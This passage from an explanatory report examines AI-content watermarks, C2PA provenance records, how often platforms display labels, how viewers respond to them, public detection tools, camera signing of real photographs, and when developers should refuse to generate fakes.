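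Favoring some words distorts the model's writing slightly. A method called Gumbel-max avoids this by using the secret key in place of the random draw that normally decides between candidate words. Over many keys, each word comes up as often as it would without a watermark, but the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. OpenAI's system, textGrain, combines the two methods and leaves part of each choice to chance, which keeps answers varied but weakens the signal (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026)). Even so, *TextSeal2* (2026), which proposes a rival system, found that textGrain caught more marked text than the other systems it compared at the same level of variety, though with some delay.

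According to rates OpenAI has published, its detector caught about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those twice as long, with a target of 1% false alarms (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Rijo also reports that detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words are changed.

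A 1% false-alarm rate is much looser than 1 in 75,000. If a platform ran this detector at that 1% rate on 10,000 posts of 200 tokens, 100 of them watermarked, it would flag about 80 of the watermarked posts and 99 of the others, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The platform could require stronger evidence, such as the z of 4.2 in the example. If textGrain's scores spread out as they do in the simpler method, that threshold would eliminate nearly all the false flags but catch only about 14 of the 100 watermarked posts.

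### What the main developers apply now

| Company | Images, audio and video | Text | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA records and SynthID on images; SynthID on audio | Watermark for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs; approved organisations, for text |
| Google | SynthID on images, audio and video; C2PA records on Gemini images | SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 | Anyone, by uploading an image or video to Gemini |
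| Anthropic | C2PA records on files that Claude creates, where supported | Watermark in text from all supported models, worldwide | Anyone, for files; approved organisations, for text |

Companies differ most in how they mark text. EU law now requires machine-readable marks, and OpenAI watermarks text by default only in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic marks text everywhere, including in its programming tool. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models as old as Claude Opus 3 among those covered, though some of the older ones carry the mark less reliably.

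Anthropic's decision drew protests. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), the most prominent objection was that a watermark would make generated computer code worse, because code leaves little freedom in the choice of words. Anthropic says its watermark does not affect quality, and Google has published an evaluation of its own watermark on nearly 20 million live responses. But outsiders can't currently verify either company's claims about its deployed watermark.

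Meta uses its own invisible watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, combines watermarks with C2PA records, according to the European Broadcasting Union's verification team (EBU Spotlight, 2026). Both companies opened public pages for checking content in the summer of 2026.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in marking. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own computer and decide whether to run the code that adds a watermark. The developer also cannot include its secret signing key in the download, because anyone could then sign anything in the developer's name. A developer can train a watermark into the parameters, but users can train them further, which may remove it. Some companies that run closed systems also mark little or nothing. People who intend to deceive can choose a tool that does not mark its outputs, so marked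 items probably make up a smaller share of harmful fakes than of AI images in general.

When a file is unmarked, platforms have to rely on software that estimates from its content whether AI generated it, like the detectors that Yu and colleagues tested on images. Nvidia now offers a video detector for broadcasters and moderators. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

### Whether platforms show the marks

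A mark that only software can read doesn't help viewers until a platform turns it into a label. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file had a C2PA record naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube added a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. One video isn't enough to estimate how often platforms label AI content, but the loss of the record on all eight is notable because Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all help run the coalition behind the standard.

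That same month, Indicator ran a larger test. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

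Many of the failures came from companies using incompatible marks. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, explains that OpenAI and Google labelled AI-made files in a C2PA record, while Meta used an older kind of photo metadata. LinkedIn read only the C2PA record, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret Google's version of the C2PA record, so it missed Google's images. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three companies' marks, which probably explains why both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both kinds of metadata, which would take them very little effort.

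The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues gave a similar figure, 61%. All these tests took place under favorable conditions, since the researchers posted files straight from the AI system. A fake that has passed through a messaging app and two other platforms is less likely to still have its marks.

In July 2026, TikTok joined the steering committee of the C2PA coalition (The News International, 2026, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*). In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was testing labels that it applies automatically to posts that may be AI-made. In December, Instagram instead put more of the responsibility for labeling on creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

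Evidence from advertising suggests that few creators will disclose AI use voluntarily. The detection company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and flagged 3,379, about one in eleven, as containing AI media. Only two of these disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Resemble sells detection software and relied on its own judgment, so the 3,379 surely include some mistakes. If its software wrongly flagged genuine files as often as the best image detector that Yu and colleagues tested, around 600 of the flags would be wrong, but the disclosure rate would still be below 0.1%. Advertisers may also see less reason to disclose than people who post news footage.

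### From marked files to labeled posts

Coverage, the share of AI-made false items that actually carry a label, is the product of three shares:

coverage = share marked × share of marks that survive until posting × share of surviving marks that the platform shows.

If developers mark 80% of fakes, 60% of the marks survive, and platforms display 30% of the surviving marks, then platforms would display a mark on about 14% of fakes (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3). The first two values are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for false content. The upload tests give a range for the display rate.

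| Test | Uploads that the platform labeled | Coverage, if 80% of fakes are marked and 60% of marks survive |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram (Indicator, March 2026) | 14% | 7% |
| TikTok (Indicator, March 2026) | about 33% | about 16% |
| YouTube (Indicator, March 2026) | about 50% | about 24% |
| Four platforms together (Rijsbosch and colleagues) | 61% | 29% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest (Indicator, March 2026) | 67% | 32% |

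Indicator's figures include some files that the developer had marked poorly, so the last column may be slightly too low for those rows. The column may be too high for harmful fakes, because the people who make them can choose their tools. In the experiments on unlabeled posts, the estimated break-even coverage, below which labels raise overall belief in fakes, ranged from 11% to 32%.

By the same formula, getting every developer to mark every output would raise coverage only from 14% to 18%, while doubling the share of marks that platforms display would raise it to 29%. Developers can therefore add little more on their own by marking files, unless they make marks that last longer or don't need a platform's help.

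### What viewers make of a provenance badge

Fewer researchers have studied badges that open a file's history than plain AI labels. In an early survey experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often made people trust deceptive pictures less, especially when it showed that a picture combined several others.

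Feng and colleagues also tested badges that reported the record as incomplete or invalid. These led some participants to disbelieve honest pictures, because people confused whether a file's history is reliable with whether the picture is truthful. Ordinary compression can invalidate a record, so a platform that displayed a warning for every broken record would cast doubt on many genuine photographs. It seems better to show nothing when a record fails the check.

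In a newer survey experiment on simpler notices, Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to see posts with one of ten AI label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to think the content was AI-made, which The Washington Post cites as evidence that labels inform viewers. But trust in the labels varied by design, and the labels didn't significantly change whether people said they would like, comment on or share the posts. Plain AI labels also barely affected sharing intentions in the larger American experiments.

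No randomised test on a live platform has shown what effect a C2PA badge has. The effect probably differs from the survey results, partly because many badges show their details only after a click, and people scrolling through a feed may never click. YouTube's notice on the Post's video would have reached only viewers who opened the description.

IPTC reports that Maurice Jakesch, who ran the experiment on Airbnb profiles, told Indicator that an inconsistent and incomplete labeling system may have unexpected consequences for trust online.

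### What a developer can honestly state

A developer knows that its system made a picture but can't know what caption someone will add later. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that its marks don't guarantee that content is accurate or presented in the correct context. A developer can supply the information for an origin label, but a falsity label has to come from someone who has checked the claim. The combined wording that lowered belief most in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues described content as AI-generated and misleading, which requires information from both. A platform could show the developer's mark as soon as a post appears and add the warning once a fact-checker has found the post misleading.

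Even the statement of origin can mislead, particularly for text. People use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, and Anthropic warns that the resulting text can carry a mark even if the ideas and most of the work came from someone else. Altay and Gilardi found that readers tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did all the work. If a platform put that label on all watermarked text, it would discredit health advice that a doctor wrote and a chatbot only corrected for grammar. "Processed with AI" would be more accurate but would give readers almost no information. This is a good reason to leave text watermarks to investigators and not display them to readers.

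Hidden marks should go on all AI-generated images, since viewers don't see the marks and nobody can predict which jokes will later circulate without their context. The invented theme-park accident began as entertainment, and a mark on the original reel could help a fact-checker who later sees it presented as news. Visible labels should go only on realistic depictions of events and people, where YouTube's rules already require them. A label on a cartoon gives viewers no new information, and in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI labels made people less willing to accept true claims accompanied by AI pictures.

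The wording of a visible mark also matters, because a developer can't rely on the platform to explain it. "Not a photograph" would tell viewers of the Learjet picture what they needed to know without suggesting that no plane had crashed. Nobody has tested that phrase against "AI-generated" or a brand name, though the experiment would be cheap.

### Marks for platforms and marks for people

Most developers have focused on machine-readable marks, which help viewers only if platforms cooperate. Visible marks don't depend on platforms, so if 80% of fakes were marked and 60% of marks survived, coverage would be 48% instead of 14%. The actual advantage would be smaller, because deceivers can see visible marks and have a reason to remove them, so fewer than 60% would survive on harmful fakes. But visible marks would still cover more fakes than hidden ones as long as more than 18% of the visible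 marks survived.

Visible marks are a drawback for honest users, who may not want a logo across a wedding invitation or a shop's advertisement. Sora's rules made some allowance for this by letting customers on its most expensive plan download some videos without the mark. A reasonable compromise would be to put visible marks by default on realistic video of people and events, which has the most potential to deceive, and only hidden marks on everything else.

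Visible marks may also help chatbots. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on Sora videos with and without the mark. According to NewsGuard, the mark seemed to prompt the chatbots to search more thoroughly for fact-checks of the claims in the videos. Many Community Notes cite chatbots, so more thorough searches could also improve corrections.

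### Public checking tools

Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok offer public tools that let journalists and users check for marks that a platform has ignored. In general, each tool recognises only its own company's content, so a fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin has to try them one after another. If none finds a mark, the picture could still be AI-made. OpenAI's adoption of Google's watermark technology may eventually allow a shared check, which OpenAI says it hopes to support.

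In August 2026, after new legal duties took effect in the EU and California, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 providers of AI image, video and audio tools. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own AI tool (Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). A month earlier, Reuters had found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after a common kind of edit, according to EBU Spotlight. Meta replied that the detector was a preview.

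A small test of Google's system had better results. NewsGuard removed the visible marks from five Google AI images, and Gemini still recognised all five, presumably because the invisible marks remained. Five images are too few to estimate a rate, but the result illustrates why a developer would want to use more than one kind of mark.

A public detector lets people who want to remove a mark check whether they have succeeded. OpenAI limits how many files an organisation can check and forbids repeated queries aimed at evading a watermark. It keeps its text detector off the public web, citing missed watermarks and false positives. The calculation with 10,000 posts supports that decision. If anyone could paste a stranger's post into a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, many people would be wrongly accused, and few accusers would know how to weigh the result. But the restriction makes it harder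 for outsiders to verify OpenAI's figures, so the approved researchers should be free to publish what they find.

### Marking real photographs

Camera makers can use the same C2PA standard to sign photographs when someone takes them, and Sony and Nikon belong to the coalition. This would help with real pictures that carry false captions, which AI labels can't address. The capture date is more useful here than proof that a camera took the picture. A signed date of 2015 would have contradicted the claim that the Burj Khalifa was burning in March 2026, without a reverse image search.

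However, signed photographs could make unsigned ones look less credible, as "TRUE" stamps did to unstamped headlines, and most existing photographs are unsigned. Bandara described to the Post a possible dystopia in which people mistrust every photograph and video until somebody proves it real.

Platforms could reduce this harm by showing capture dates only when they help establish whether a post is accurate, for example when it presents an old picture as today's news. Software could compare the signed date with the date in the caption and alert a reviewer. Photographers would also need the option to leave out their names and locations, since a record that identifies who filmed a police beating could endanger that person.

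### Refusing some requests

All of these marks are meant to inform people about a fake once it is in circulation. A developer can instead refuse to make the fake. When OpenAI launched Sora, it said the tool would not produce violent scenes or depict public figures without their consent. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* found that people could easily get around some of the safeguards, and could not explain why Sora made some videos and refused others.

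The main argument against refusing is that people will go to another tool, perhaps one that adds no marks. That is a real drawback, but it would have to be very common to outweigh the benefit. Suppose a label prevents 30% of a fake's harm, as in the earlier example, and 14% of all fakes, marked or not, end up labeled. If the developer makes every requested fake, labels prevent about 4% of the total harm. Refusing would prevent more unless over 96% of refused users made an equally harmful fake elsewhere. Committed deceivers might come close to that figure for a deepfake of a politician just before a vote, but people acting on impulse probably would not.

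This calculation leaves out the legitimate requests that a developer would also refuse. A developer that declined every picture of a burning building would stop film-makers and fire-safety trainers along with deceivers, and it couldn't tell them apart because deceivers add the false caption later. Refusal therefore makes most sense where the depiction is harmful whatever its caption. Sexual images of real people are the clearest case. Realistic clips of identifiable people confessing to crimes come next, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that such clips still influence many viewers who accept that the clips are fake.
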